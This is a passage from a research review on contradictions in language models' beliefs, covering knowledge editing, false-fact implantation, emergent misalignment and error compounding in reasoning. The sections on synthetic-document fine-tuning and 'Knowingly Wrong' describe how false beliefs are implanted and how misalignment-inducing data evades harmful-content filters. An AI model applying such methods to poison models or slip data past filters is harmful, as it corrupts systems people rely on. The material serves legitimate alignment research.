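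The zeros on the Paisley Park test may have a simpler cause. The edit changes what early and middle layers produce when the model reads the name "Prince", but the question does not contain that name. If the model works out in a later layer that the founder is Prince, it has already passed the edited weights. None of these studies tested this directly. However, two methods that act later in the network, changing the model's activations while it answers instead of its weights, scored between 0.24 and 0.45 on these questions in Cao and colleagues' tests. Both rely on a separate detector to decide whether a question concerns the edit, which may account for some of the improvement.

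### Edits that miss the reverse question

Models may fail the logical test about Nicholas Carminowe because of the reversal curse. The edit changes what the model produces after Prince's name, but the test question starts from Carminowe's.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports the same problem in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. LLaDA's answers to reverse questions matched the new fact 22.4 per cent of the time before the edit and 22.5 per cent after it. For Dream, the rate went from 20.3 to 20.1 per cent. In LLaDA, a reverse question triggered only about 8 per cent of the change made by the edit, compared with about 61 per cent for a paraphrase of the original sentence.

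The researchers then stored the reverse direction as a second association, using several partly hidden versions of the sentence. Scores on reverse questions rose to 63.2 per cent for LLaDA and 83.6 per cent for Dream. Published editing methods improve these scores by less than three points for ordinary left-to-right models.

The one-way edits did improve the models' judgements about reversed statements, by 8 points for LLaDA and 14 for Dream. The prompts for these judgements contain both names, as do the multiple-choice tests of the reversal curse.

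### Stating the new fact in context

Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence that began "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. On average, this method scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on a LLaMA model. For popular subjects, GPT-3, whose weights they could not edit, scored 65.6 per cent on questions like the one about Paisley Park. It scored only 31.0 per cent on logical generalisation, partly because it often declined to answer.

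Another benchmark, MQuAKE, uses questions that need two to four steps. For example, if an edit changes the author of the novel *Misery* from Stephen King to Richard Dawkins, the author's citizenship should also change from American to British. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used MQuAKE to compare editing with several kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of questions that two small models answered correctly on MQuAKE's counterfactual edits.

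| Method | GPT-J | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 18.1 | 12.2 |
| MEMIT | 12.3 | 9.0 |
| New fact in the prompt | 67.2 | 20.6 |
| The same, with "Think step by step" | 59.3 | 20.0 |
| New fact with worked examples | 81.7 | 87.3 |

Each worked example broke a question into steps, such as "Ellie Kemper is a citizen of Croatia" followed by "Croatia's head of state is Zoran Milanović". Once a model has written "Croatia", it only has to recall a fact about Croatia that the edit did not change. The examples came from MQuAKE, so they matched the test questions unusually well. The models also got each question in three wordings and needed to answer only one correctly.

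In-context editing does not always work better than changing the weights. In Cao and colleagues' tests, LLaMA 2 7B gave the new fact 93 per cent of the time after reading it in the prompt, but scored 0.05 on aliases and 0.00 on questions like the one about Paisley Park. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-J did worse on RippleEdits with "Imagine that" (26.1 per cent) than with MEMIT (50.2 per cent), while Vicuna-7B did better with "Imagine that" (82.0 against 59.3 per cent). The benefit therefore seems to depend on the prompt and on how well the model can reason from it. These models are too weak to show how well current systems would do.

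A fact in the prompt lasts only for that conversation, unless a memory tool retrieves it from a separate store and supplies it again. MeLLo, a method of this kind, answered 68.7 per cent of the MQuAKE questions correctly with GPT-3 when the store held one edit, but 41.2 per cent when it held 3,000. Zhao and colleagues' method searched for facts related to each reasoning step, and its accuracy with GPT-3 fell only from 89.7 to 80.9 per cent. Even successful retrieval leaves the old fact in the weights, and the model may still use it whenever the store does not supply the new one.

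### Editors that add the consequences

Some editing methods first work out the consequences of a changed fact, then add them to the model's weights along with it. ChainEdit derives the consequences with logical rules, and GLAME uses a knowledge graph, a database of connected facts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* that a method also has to consider the facts that should stay the same. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, an average of 63 per cent of the facts that should have changed did, but the edits also made the model lose 65 per cent of the facts it should have kept.

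Their method, JNO, first lists facts that should change with the edit and nearby facts that should not. It then chooses new values for all the facts that should change together, by minimising

loss = Σᵢ −log P(new answer i) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ) × |vᵢ − W × kᵢ|² + β Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ × |vᵢ − vⱼ|²

The first sum is small when the new values produce the right answers. The second penalises large changes, especially for facts whose keys resemble the key of a fact to be kept (a high dᵢ). The third penalises very different values for facts with similar keys (a high sᵢⱼ), because one change to the weights could hardly produce both. The numbers α and β set the strength of the penalties. If the chosen values do not make the right answers probable enough, the method rejects the edit, as it did for 3.7 per cent of edits in the main test.

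Huang and colleagues tested their method on 839 popular edits from RippleEdits. On LLaMA 3, it scored 72.1 per cent on logical generalisation, compared with 63.1 for GLAME and 60.5 for AlphaEdit. On other relations of the same subject, it scored 72.4 per cent, compared with 56.3 and 55.7. When it was not allowed to refuse edits, its scores fell to 66.4 and 66.5 per cent, still higher than those of the other methods. However, its success rate on the requested edits was slightly lower, at 96.2 per cent compared with 99.2 for AlphaEdit.

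AlphaEdit's 60.5 per cent here is not comparable with its 0.210 in Park and colleagues' test, because Huang and colleagues gave every method a list of related facts to edit along with the changed fact, and they counted failed edits. Their scores therefore partly measure whether a method can store the consequences it is given, rather than whether the model works them out. This approach also depends on the list being correct. In an audit of 200 edits from RippleEdits, 92.5 per cent of the lists contained no invalid or conflicting facts among those checked. But no list can include every consequence of a fact, so a model edited this way may still contradict itself on facts outside the list.

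### Which consequences are right

Many test edits assert something false, and it is often unclear what else would be true if they were true. Cohen and colleagues created about half of their edits by replacing the real object with a random one of the same type, for example by making London the capital of France. London might then be a French city, or France might have its government abroad. They also expect that moving Rome from Italy to France would change the language spoken there, but that would depend on when and how Rome became French.

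The test about DiCaprio's language has this problem. Qin and colleagues count "Arabic" as correct, but an American actor who became a Syrian citizen would probably still speak English. The Prince example is ambiguous too. Cohen and colleagues list his mother among the facts that must not change, but under one of their rules for generating tests, siblings have the same mother. Applying that rule to Prince and Nicholas Carminowe may require changing the mother of at least one of them. If they are half-brothers, neither mother has to change. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

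This objection weakens scores that depend on such guesses, but it does not explain every failure. If Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince must be Carminowe's sibling. A model also contradicts itself, whatever else is true, if it names Syria both as DiCaprio's country of citizenship and as a country he is not a citizen of. The same goes for the question about Paisley Park Records as long as the model still believes that Prince founded the label, and the edit gives it no reason to stop believing this. The scores of zero on such questions are therefore the clearest evidence that these edits leave models incoherent.

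## How a false or conflicting fact in training affects other beliefs and behaviour

Knowledge editing can leave a model with contradictory beliefs, such as that Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's sibling but Prince is not Carminowe's. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, a rule known as the principle of explosion. Suppose someone accepts both "Ana is taller than Ben" and "Ana is not taller than Ben". The first statement implies that either Ana is taller than Ben or the moon is made of cheese, because an "either–or" statement is true if one of its parts is true. The second statement rules out the part about Ana, so the moon must be made of cheese, and the same steps would prove any other statement.

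Language models often contradict themselves and still answer most questions sensibly, partly because they do not work out everything that follows from what they have learned. But training a model on a fact that conflicts with its other beliefs can change its answers to logically unrelated questions. The effects range from using one word in the wrong places to giving dangerous advice.

### Fabricated facts that last and spread

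Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, added five invented paragraphs, one at a time, to the fine-tuning of Google's PaLM model. Each paragraph contradicted common knowledge at several points. One claimed that mammals came to earth 79 million years ago. After the model had seen a paragraph in 200 different wordings, its training continued on ordinary instructions. It could still supply the false details 10,000 training steps later, and ten exposures were enough for it to retain some of them. Sun and colleagues say these memories last tens of thousands of steps, but the runs they describe cover only about 10,000 steps after the last exposure.

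The model forgot other paragraphs much sooner if they used the same key words in plausible statements or contained the false paragraph's words in random order.

The false details also appeared in other answers. After learning the false figure of 79 million years, the model used the digits 7 and 9 in answers about the running speed of mammals, the distance they travelled and their DNA content. The researchers call this priming, after the psychological effect in which one experience influences the response to the next.

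Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied priming with 1,320 short texts, each in a separate training run. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, the model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. They measured the effect on a set of test prompts about the same theme:

priming = average over prompts of [p(key word after training) / p(key word before training)]

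If the probability of "vermilion" as the colour of sand rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, that prompt contributes a value of 100.

The best predictor of priming was the key word's probability in its text before training. Priming was common when this probability was below about 0.001 and rare when it was higher. The pattern appeared after only three exposures and also held for Gemma and Llama models. The researchers tested whether surprise causes priming by rewriting the 48 texts with the strongest effects so that intermediate ideas led up to the key word. This reduced the typical priming score by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by 50 per cent in the other two models.

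Priming is much narrower than logical explosion. It makes one word more likely, mainly in answers on the same theme, and a colour word has far less effect on answers about countries. It also doesn't require a contradiction, since the claim that joy is vermilion is compatible with sand being any colour. However, the surprise of an unexpected word cannot fully explain priming. The jumbled paragraphs in the 2024 experiments caused little priming, although their key words were presumably hard to predict too.

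A model can also learn the text without most of the priming. When Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 8 per cent of the changes to PaLM 2's weights, the typical priming score fell by 96 per cent, but the model still memorised the text. They do not know why this works, or what mechanism causes priming.

### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

A model that repeats a false statement may not use it for anything else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, therefore measured the depth of a belief in three ways: whether the model applies it in related tasks, whether it keeps the belief under challenge, and whether its internal activations resemble those for true statements. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time, ranging from plausible news to absurd physics. They compared three methods:

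- a persuasive prompt
- AlphaEdit, the editing method described earlier, applied to many single-sentence claims
- fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One of the false facts was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. To see whether the model would use it, the researchers asked it for smart-oven software, safety rules for a bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and invented documents led the model to apply most of the false facts in tasks like these, while AlphaEdit mostly failed to do so.

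Models trained on documents usually kept the false belief under pressure, but prompted models often gave it up. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense. They also had a second model argue against the false fact for four turns. In a reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken beliefs learned from documents.

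Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law (the true law is an inverse square) used the false law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the errors in a text that stated this law, it identified the law as false. The model thus held two incompatible beliefs about gravity and used one or the other depending on the type of question.

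The evidence from a model's internal activations depends on how strict the test is. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the facts implanted by documents or prompts as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, and these identified all but the most plausible falsehoods. However, the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have detected traces of that style, so the result does not prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods they identified.

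Training on invented documents can also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones, even things the documents don't mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this reality drift. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including tavoxidine, a made-up name that did not appear in the training documents. They compared two training methods. The usual method trains a finished model on the documents. The other, which they call grafting, trains an earlier version that has only been pre-trained, then adds the resulting weight changes to the finished model. The table gives averages across five false claims for Qwen3-14B, at a stage of training where both methods had produced about the same level of belief in the claims.

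| Model | Belief in the false claims | Gap between real and made-up things | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Usual method | 84.2 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

The gap is the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for made-up ones, in percentage points. Decisiveness measures how consistently the model chooses one thing over another. A pair scores 80 if the model chooses one of the two with a probability of 0.9, and zero if it is equally likely to choose either.

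The grafted model believed the false claims about as strongly but was damaged much less, so the claims alone cannot explain the damage. Nutter and colleagues suspect that the usual method disrupts what the finished model learned after pre-training.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, also found reality drift in a smaller Qwen model, which became worse at telling real things from invented ones after training on a single false fact. They then trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time. This model kept most of the original model's ability to make this distinction. In simple tests, it treated new false facts in its prompt as its own knowledge 86 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the original model. But it abandoned them under pressure more readily than models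 trained on one fact each.

### Training on answers that the model disbelieves

Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers in one field, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers in other fields, an effect called emergent misalignment. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues found in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) that fine-tuning on false but harmless answers can have the same effect.

The researchers had models write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite them three times to make them worse. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the mildest level included the answer Madrid, and the worst included the claim that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each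 level in each field, then asked each copy open questions unrelated to its training, such as how to make a quick buck.

In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4 per cent after training on the mildest errors to over 60 per cent after training on the worst. In all four fields, the more the original model disbelieved the training answers, the more misaligned it became after training, with a correlation above 0.8 on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. The models lost little general ability. This does not look like logical explosion, in which a contradiction would lead to good advice as readily as bad.

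The trained models were also inconsistent about the subjects they had been trained on. When they answered freely, their errors were about as bad as those in their training data, but when they chose from six options, their probabilities still favoured the true answer. The worse the training answers were, the less a truth probe could distinguish answers of that kind from true ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call the disagreement between these results internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment.

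Their second experiment changed one fact at a time, as in knowledge editing. They chose 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B clearly believed, such as the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership. For each fact, the model answered a set of questions under three kinds of prompt:

- The true version described what really happened.
- The instructed version told the model to answer incorrectly, on the basis that Remain had won, and never to admit that this was false.
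- The immersive version described a world in which Remain had won, along with the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

The researchers deleted these prompts before fine-tuning, so the copies they trained saw only the questions and answers. After training on either false version, the models asserted the false fact. A truth probe measured how much of the original belief remained:

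surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated statements

For the instructed version, the more the model still believed the true fact after training, the more misaligned it was. The correlation across facts was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on the other. The immersive version usually left the model believing the false fact more than the true one. It caused less misalignment than the instructed version for all 12 facts on the first question set and for 11 on the second, where the two versions tied for a fact about mitochondria.

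Filters for harmful content would not have caught either version. Two automatic checks flagged at most roughly 2 per cent of the answers about any false fact, but at least 76 per cent of the answers in sets of bad medical and financial advice.

### Whether the conflict causes the misalignment

The correlations come from very few facts. Pluto was an exception, with more misalignment than its surviving belief predicted. Elsewhere, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues give the same figure of 0.96 for a calculation that excludes Pluto, so the figure probably describes only 11 facts. With about a dozen data points, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation between roughly 0.3 and 0.9. The facts also differ in more than how firmly the model believes them. For example, a false answer about the largest ocean may look more like a lie than one about a vote in the German parliament.

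Comparing the two false versions avoids this problem, because the fact stays the same. But the two sets of answers differ in style as well as in how well they implant the belief. A simple program that counts words could tell instructed answers from immersive ones 89 per cent of the time. The instructed answers also scored higher on a measure of sycophancy for all seven facts checked, perhaps because the prompt demanded obedience. Even when two models had the same surviving belief, the one trained on immersive answers tended to be less misaligned, so something other than surviving belief must also affect misalignment.

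The two experiments are also less consistent with each other than they seem. In the first, misalignment was highest when the probe had the most trouble distinguishing the truth from the false claim, and the evidence that the model still favoured the truth came from multiple-choice questions. In the second, misalignment was highest when the probe could still clearly distinguish the two. Each result therefore involves a different disagreement between two measures of belief. A better test would implant a false fact to different depths, then train each model on the same answers.

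Another explanation is that the model learns to play a dishonest or malicious character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then looked for activation patterns that had become stronger. Strengthening one of these patterns, which they call the toxic persona feature, made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) achieved similar control over four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. The causal evidence for this explanation is stronger than for internal inconsistency, because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly.

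A learned character could also explain why it matters whether a model still holds its original belief, because that affects what its answers imply about the speaker. If the model says that Remain won the Brexit referendum but still believes that Leave won, its answers fit a character who lies. An honest character would give the same answers if the model had come to believe that Remain won.

Some results fit the character explanation less well. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, although obvious errors should be stronger evidence that the adviser is lying. This also conflicts with the steady rise reported in *Knowingly Wrong*. The difference may come partly from the scoring, since models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which Wang and colleagues counted as incoherent and replaced. Weckauff, Zhang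 and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some models gave harmful answers but still identified themselves as aligned. These models may have no consistent character, but a dishonest character might also claim to be aligned.

One way to separate the two explanations is to train a model on wrong answers that the prompt asks for, so that giving them is not dishonest. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers and kept the prompt requesting obviously incorrect answers in the training data. When the model had written the training answers itself, 11.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the same prompt. None were misaligned under two similar prompts, one of which asked for right answers. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the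 training prompt fell from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent when the training data included the reasoning behind each wrong answer.

These results favour the character explanation, because the answers were just as false but the misalignment was mostly limited to one prompt. They don't explain why a model that was only following a request became misaligned under that prompt.

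## How inconsistency grows within a conversation or a chain of reasoning

A model can start to contradict itself without any change to its weights, because the text it reads before each answer includes its own earlier answers. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that Ben is taller than Ana, but the software happens to pick "Ana is taller". If the user then asks who should stand in the back row of a photograph, the model may answer "Ana" to stay consistent with its earlier answer. The conversation would then be locally consistent but contradict what the model would say in a new conversation, where it would probably answer "Ben" to both questions.

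### Mistakes that make further mistakes more likely

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets t steps right in a row with probability p^t. With p = 0.99, this falls to one half after 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that the chance of an error does not stay constant. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn. The models had to add that word's number to a running total. An answer counted as right if it correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake did not automatically make later answers count as wrong.

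Accuracy still fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a record in which they controlled the share of errors. When the record had no errors, the largest models were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and increasing model size did not prevent this. The researchers suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue an error-filled record with more errors.

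*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this kind of growth with a simple approximation:

error probability at step t ≈ q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

Here q is the error probability when all earlier steps are right, and c is the strength of the effect of earlier errors. If q is 0.01 and c is 0.05, the error probability rises from 1 per cent at the first step to about 11 per cent at the fiftieth. The formula is an illustration, and the paper does not fit it to data.

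The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested reasoned before each answer, even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because the models' written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

Reasoning models that do examine a wrong answer can still follow it. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem and told them to check it before writing their own. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B fell by 27 to 38 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about six points on any set. Open-weight models mostly did worse even when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. In a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, their new attempts were also closer in structure to the wrong one than attempts made without it.

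GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, but rose when it solved each problem several times from scratch and the researchers took the most common answer. Separate attempts can contradict each other, but a mistake in one does not carry over to the others.

Deleting a mistake from the record does not always help an agent, a model that acts on things such as files or websites. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that deleting it does harm when the mistake remains in the files or websites themselves.

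### Slips in written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is part of its context, so a mistake near the beginning can affect everything after it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, split a small model's solutions to competition problems into segments. They had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each segment was valid given the problem and the segments before it, and people checked its judgements. Over 85 per cent of the switches from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30 per cent of a solution. In 43.5 per cent of the failed solutions, only one segment was invalid. The reasoning that followed was locally consistent with the mistake and often long.

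The researchers then had the model continue several times from the last valid segment. In more than 20 per cent of the failures, at least one continuation reached the right answer. The model was also less certain than usual about its next words at the point where it went wrong. Some of these failures therefore came from an unlucky choice between continuations rather than missing knowledge. However, the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and some of the retries may have succeeded by chance.

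Later corrections do not reliably remove a mistake. *FoE* (2026) describes "fake corrections", which change the wording but keep the wrong value or assumption. But a model does not always use what it has written. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this by altering a step in a model's reasoning. In one puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, the model used the altered positions and gave the wrong answer. In other cases, it calculated the right answer without using the altered step. It seldom corrected the step openly in computational tasks, but did so more often in tasks that required a judgement about language.

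### How doubt adds up along a chain

Even a coherent reasoner becomes less sure of a conclusion as the argument for it gets longer. If a conclusion follows from two premises, it can be false only if at least one of them is false. The doubt about the conclusion, meaning 1 minus the credence in it, should therefore be no greater than the doubts about the premises added together. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, extends this result, which the philosophers Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams established in the 1960s and 1970s, to credences that are only approximately coherent:

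doubt about the conclusion ≤ doubt about the starting point + n × (m × ε + δ)

The chain has n steps. Each step uses the previous result and up to m additional premises, and the doubt about each additional premise is at most ε. The doubt about a step's result may exceed the total doubt about its premises by at most δ, the incoherence allowed per step.

If each of ten steps uses one additional premise, with a doubt of 0.01 about each premise and an incoherence of 0.01 per step, the steps add at most 10 × (0.01 + 0.01), or 0.2, of doubt. A model that is certain of the starting point must then have a credence of at least 0.8 in the conclusion. For a fully coherent model the minimum would be 0.9, because only the premises would add doubt.

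The bound holds only if the model's credences meet the condition at every step, which is hard to check from written reasoning. When a model writes "so x = 7", the text does not show whether the model's credence was 0.98 or 0.6. The next step starts from this unqualified statement, so the model can reach the end of the chain with no sign of the doubt it should have accumulated. Dragonevskiy argues that bets could expose such overconfidence. However, the inequality above only sets a minimum for the credence in the conclusion. The conclusion may be well supported for reasons outside the chain, so a very high credence is incoherent only if something else limits it.

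### Secrets that the model never writes down

Models also contradict themselves about things never stated in the conversation. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose a target, either one of ten numbers or one of ten things such as animals, and answer another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn, the researchers asked the model which target it had chosen, using a copy of the conversation so that the model wouldn't see its earlier replies to this question. The drift rate is the number of times the named target changed, divided by the number of turns.

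The table gives average drift rates and the share of number games in which a judge model found contradictory answers, all in per cent.

| Model | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, things | Number games with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 23 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17 | 11 | 43 |
| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 29 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38 | 38 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 54 | 27 | 29 |
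| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71 | 33 | 0 |

The target changed at least once in almost every game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a different number after every turn, yet the judge found no contradictions in its answers. Random sampling cannot explain most of these changes, because the researchers switched it off wherever they could.

A model that sees only the public conversation has nowhere else to store a secret it has chosen. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that such a model cannot both leave more than one secret possible and guarantee answers that fit the one it chose. Suppose a model is asked to pick a secret number, its answers so far fit both 42 and 57, and the next question is whether the number is even. Its probability of answering "yes" depends only on its weights and the conversation, which are the same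 whichever number it "chose".

A model could avoid this by following a fixed rule, such as always choosing the first number on the list, which would let it work out the same choice again at every turn. The drift rate therefore measures how often models fail to do this, not how often they abandon a belief they held. Keeping the choice stable also helps little unless the model uses it when answering. Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers close to those it gave after the first turn. Its drift rate fell from 37 to 14 per cent, but its answers still contained contradictions in every game.

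Giving the model a private place to write solves much of the problem. Baldelli and colleagues stopped games of Hangman after four turns and continued them in separate copies. In one copy they asked the model for its secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret word was a particular one of five words that fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. Ordinary chat models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games, but in 82 to 98 per cent when they could still see their private reasoning from earlier turns.

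Products that lack such a place still fail. In November 2026, for *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT Voice, asking it to think of a five-digit number and score their guesses. It contradicted itself by the seventh turn in every game. In one, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the researchers guessed 73685, it replied that only two digits were in the right place. Five games are a small sample, but to see how quickly such errors add up, the researchers also simulated a player that took the earlier answers into account on 95 per cent of turns and ignored them on the rest. It still contradicted itself in 12 per cent of games.

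Tsujimura and colleagues also tested whether models stick to a choice they made freely, using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. They compared a model's beliefs before and after a logical conversation grew longer. Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further pre-training on code and mathematics did. The models with this training also made more logical errors, so consistent beliefs do not guarantee sound reasoning.

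### Whether a settled belief is a better one

A model's credence may also move when it answers the same question again and again. Its own answers contain no new evidence about the world, so they should not push its credence in a predictable direction. Probability theory has a name for this requirement, the martingale property:

expected later credence, given the answers so far = current credence

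This is the same averaging rule that Yamin and colleagues tested with patients' age groups. A credence may rise or fall, but the possible changes must average out to zero. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow, without expecting any particular evidence, should be more confident now.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They instructed each model to write a long series of answers to one multiple-choice question, with all its previous answers in view, and they read the probability of each option from the model's output. Averaged over many such series, Llama's probabilities shifted noticeably during about the first five answers, violating the martingale property, and then settled.

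The researchers reduced the early drift in two ways. In one, they asked the question several times in the ordinary way and put the resulting "seed answers" in the prompt before the series began. In the other, they fine-tuned the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. The table shows Llama's accuracy, in per cent, on three sets of questions.

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
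|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 61.2 | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Long series, no seed answers | 46.0 | 62.6 | 50.0 |
| Long series after five seed answers | 61.2 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Fine-tuned model with five seed answers | 62.2 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

Kim and colleagues treat the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which it cannot express immediately. This is hard to accept given the second row of the table, where the model, without seed answers, settled on much worse answers than it gave when asked directly. Seed answers restored accuracy, but only to about the level the model reached when asked directly. They had a mixed effect on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The average mismatch fell from 0.25 to 0.13 on TinyMMLU but rose from 0.11 to 0.20 on CommonsenseQA. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method stabilises beliefs whether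 or not they are true.

A belief can even satisfy the martingale property throughout and settle on an arbitrary value. For example, suppose a bag holds one red and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The expected share of red balls after the next draw always equals the current share. The share eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, depending mostly on the first few draws. A model that treats its own answers as evidence could settle on an arbitrary belief in the same way. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that models became more confident after seeing earlier answers in their context, even wrong ones, and that over three-quarters of their wrong choices repeated a mistake from the context.

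Ordinary written reasoning can entrench a belief too. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a judge model rate how strongly a model believed a claim at successive points in its reasoning. They then fitted a line to the changes:

change in belief = a + M × belief before the change

Under the martingale property, M is zero. If M is 0.1, a belief of 0.9 will on average gain 0.06 more in one step than a belief of 0.3, so the gap between strong and weak beliefs tends to grow. When models of the GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 generation reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. Random errors in the judge's first rating cannot explain this result, because they would push M below zero.

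In forecasting, where later events showed which predictions were right, predictions were less accurate when M was further from zero. He and colleagues did not find this link when models decided whether to accept academic papers, perhaps because the real acceptance decisions used as the right answers are unreliable.

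## How training on conflicting texts ties beliefs to contexts

A model may contradict itself because its training texts contradict each other. Writers often disagree with one another, but each is mostly consistent within a single text. A model that predicts these texts well will therefore tend to be consistent within a context but not across contexts.

### An incoherent encyclopedia

Andreas (2022) demonstrated this in *Language Models as Agent Models* with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its writers believed one set of statements, A, and another third believed a different set, B. The rest believed everything in both sets, even where the statements contradicted each other. Each article listed ten statements that its sole writer believed. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network on them without identifying the writers in the data.

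The trained model then wrote its own articles. Of these, 31 per cent fitted an A author, 33 per cent fitted a B author, and 36 per cent fitted only an author who believed both sets. The model had learned to keep to one author's beliefs within an article, but its articles contradicted each other just as the training articles did. A probe of its internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the model from the average internal state for A articles, it produced A statements 89 per cent of the time.

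Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect such a model, as a whole, to believe or disbelieve any of the statements. Only the authors it imitates have beliefs. To predict the model's next answer, an observer has to know which author the context suggests.

Andreas describes a similar effect in ordinary language models, whose training texts are far more complicated than lists of statements by three kinds of author. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models gave true answers about 38 per cent of the time with a standard prompt. This rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither of these altered prompts contained information about the questions.

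### Two authors and one claim

In September 2026, Dragonevskiy proved that even a perfect predictor of conflicting texts would have this kind of incoherence. Suppose half of the texts about Ana and Ben come from an author who always writes that Ana is taller, and half from an author who always writes that Ben is. The first author writes formally 80 per cent of the time and casually 20 per cent of the time, and the second does the opposite. Of every 100 formal texts, 80 are then by the first author. The best possible predictor therefore has these credences in "Ana is taller":

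credence in a formal context = (1 + ρ)/2 = 0.8

credence in a casual context = (1 − ρ)/2 = 0.2

Here ρ is how strongly style reveals the author. It would be 0 if both authors wrote alike and 1 if each had a style of their own. In this example it is 0.6.

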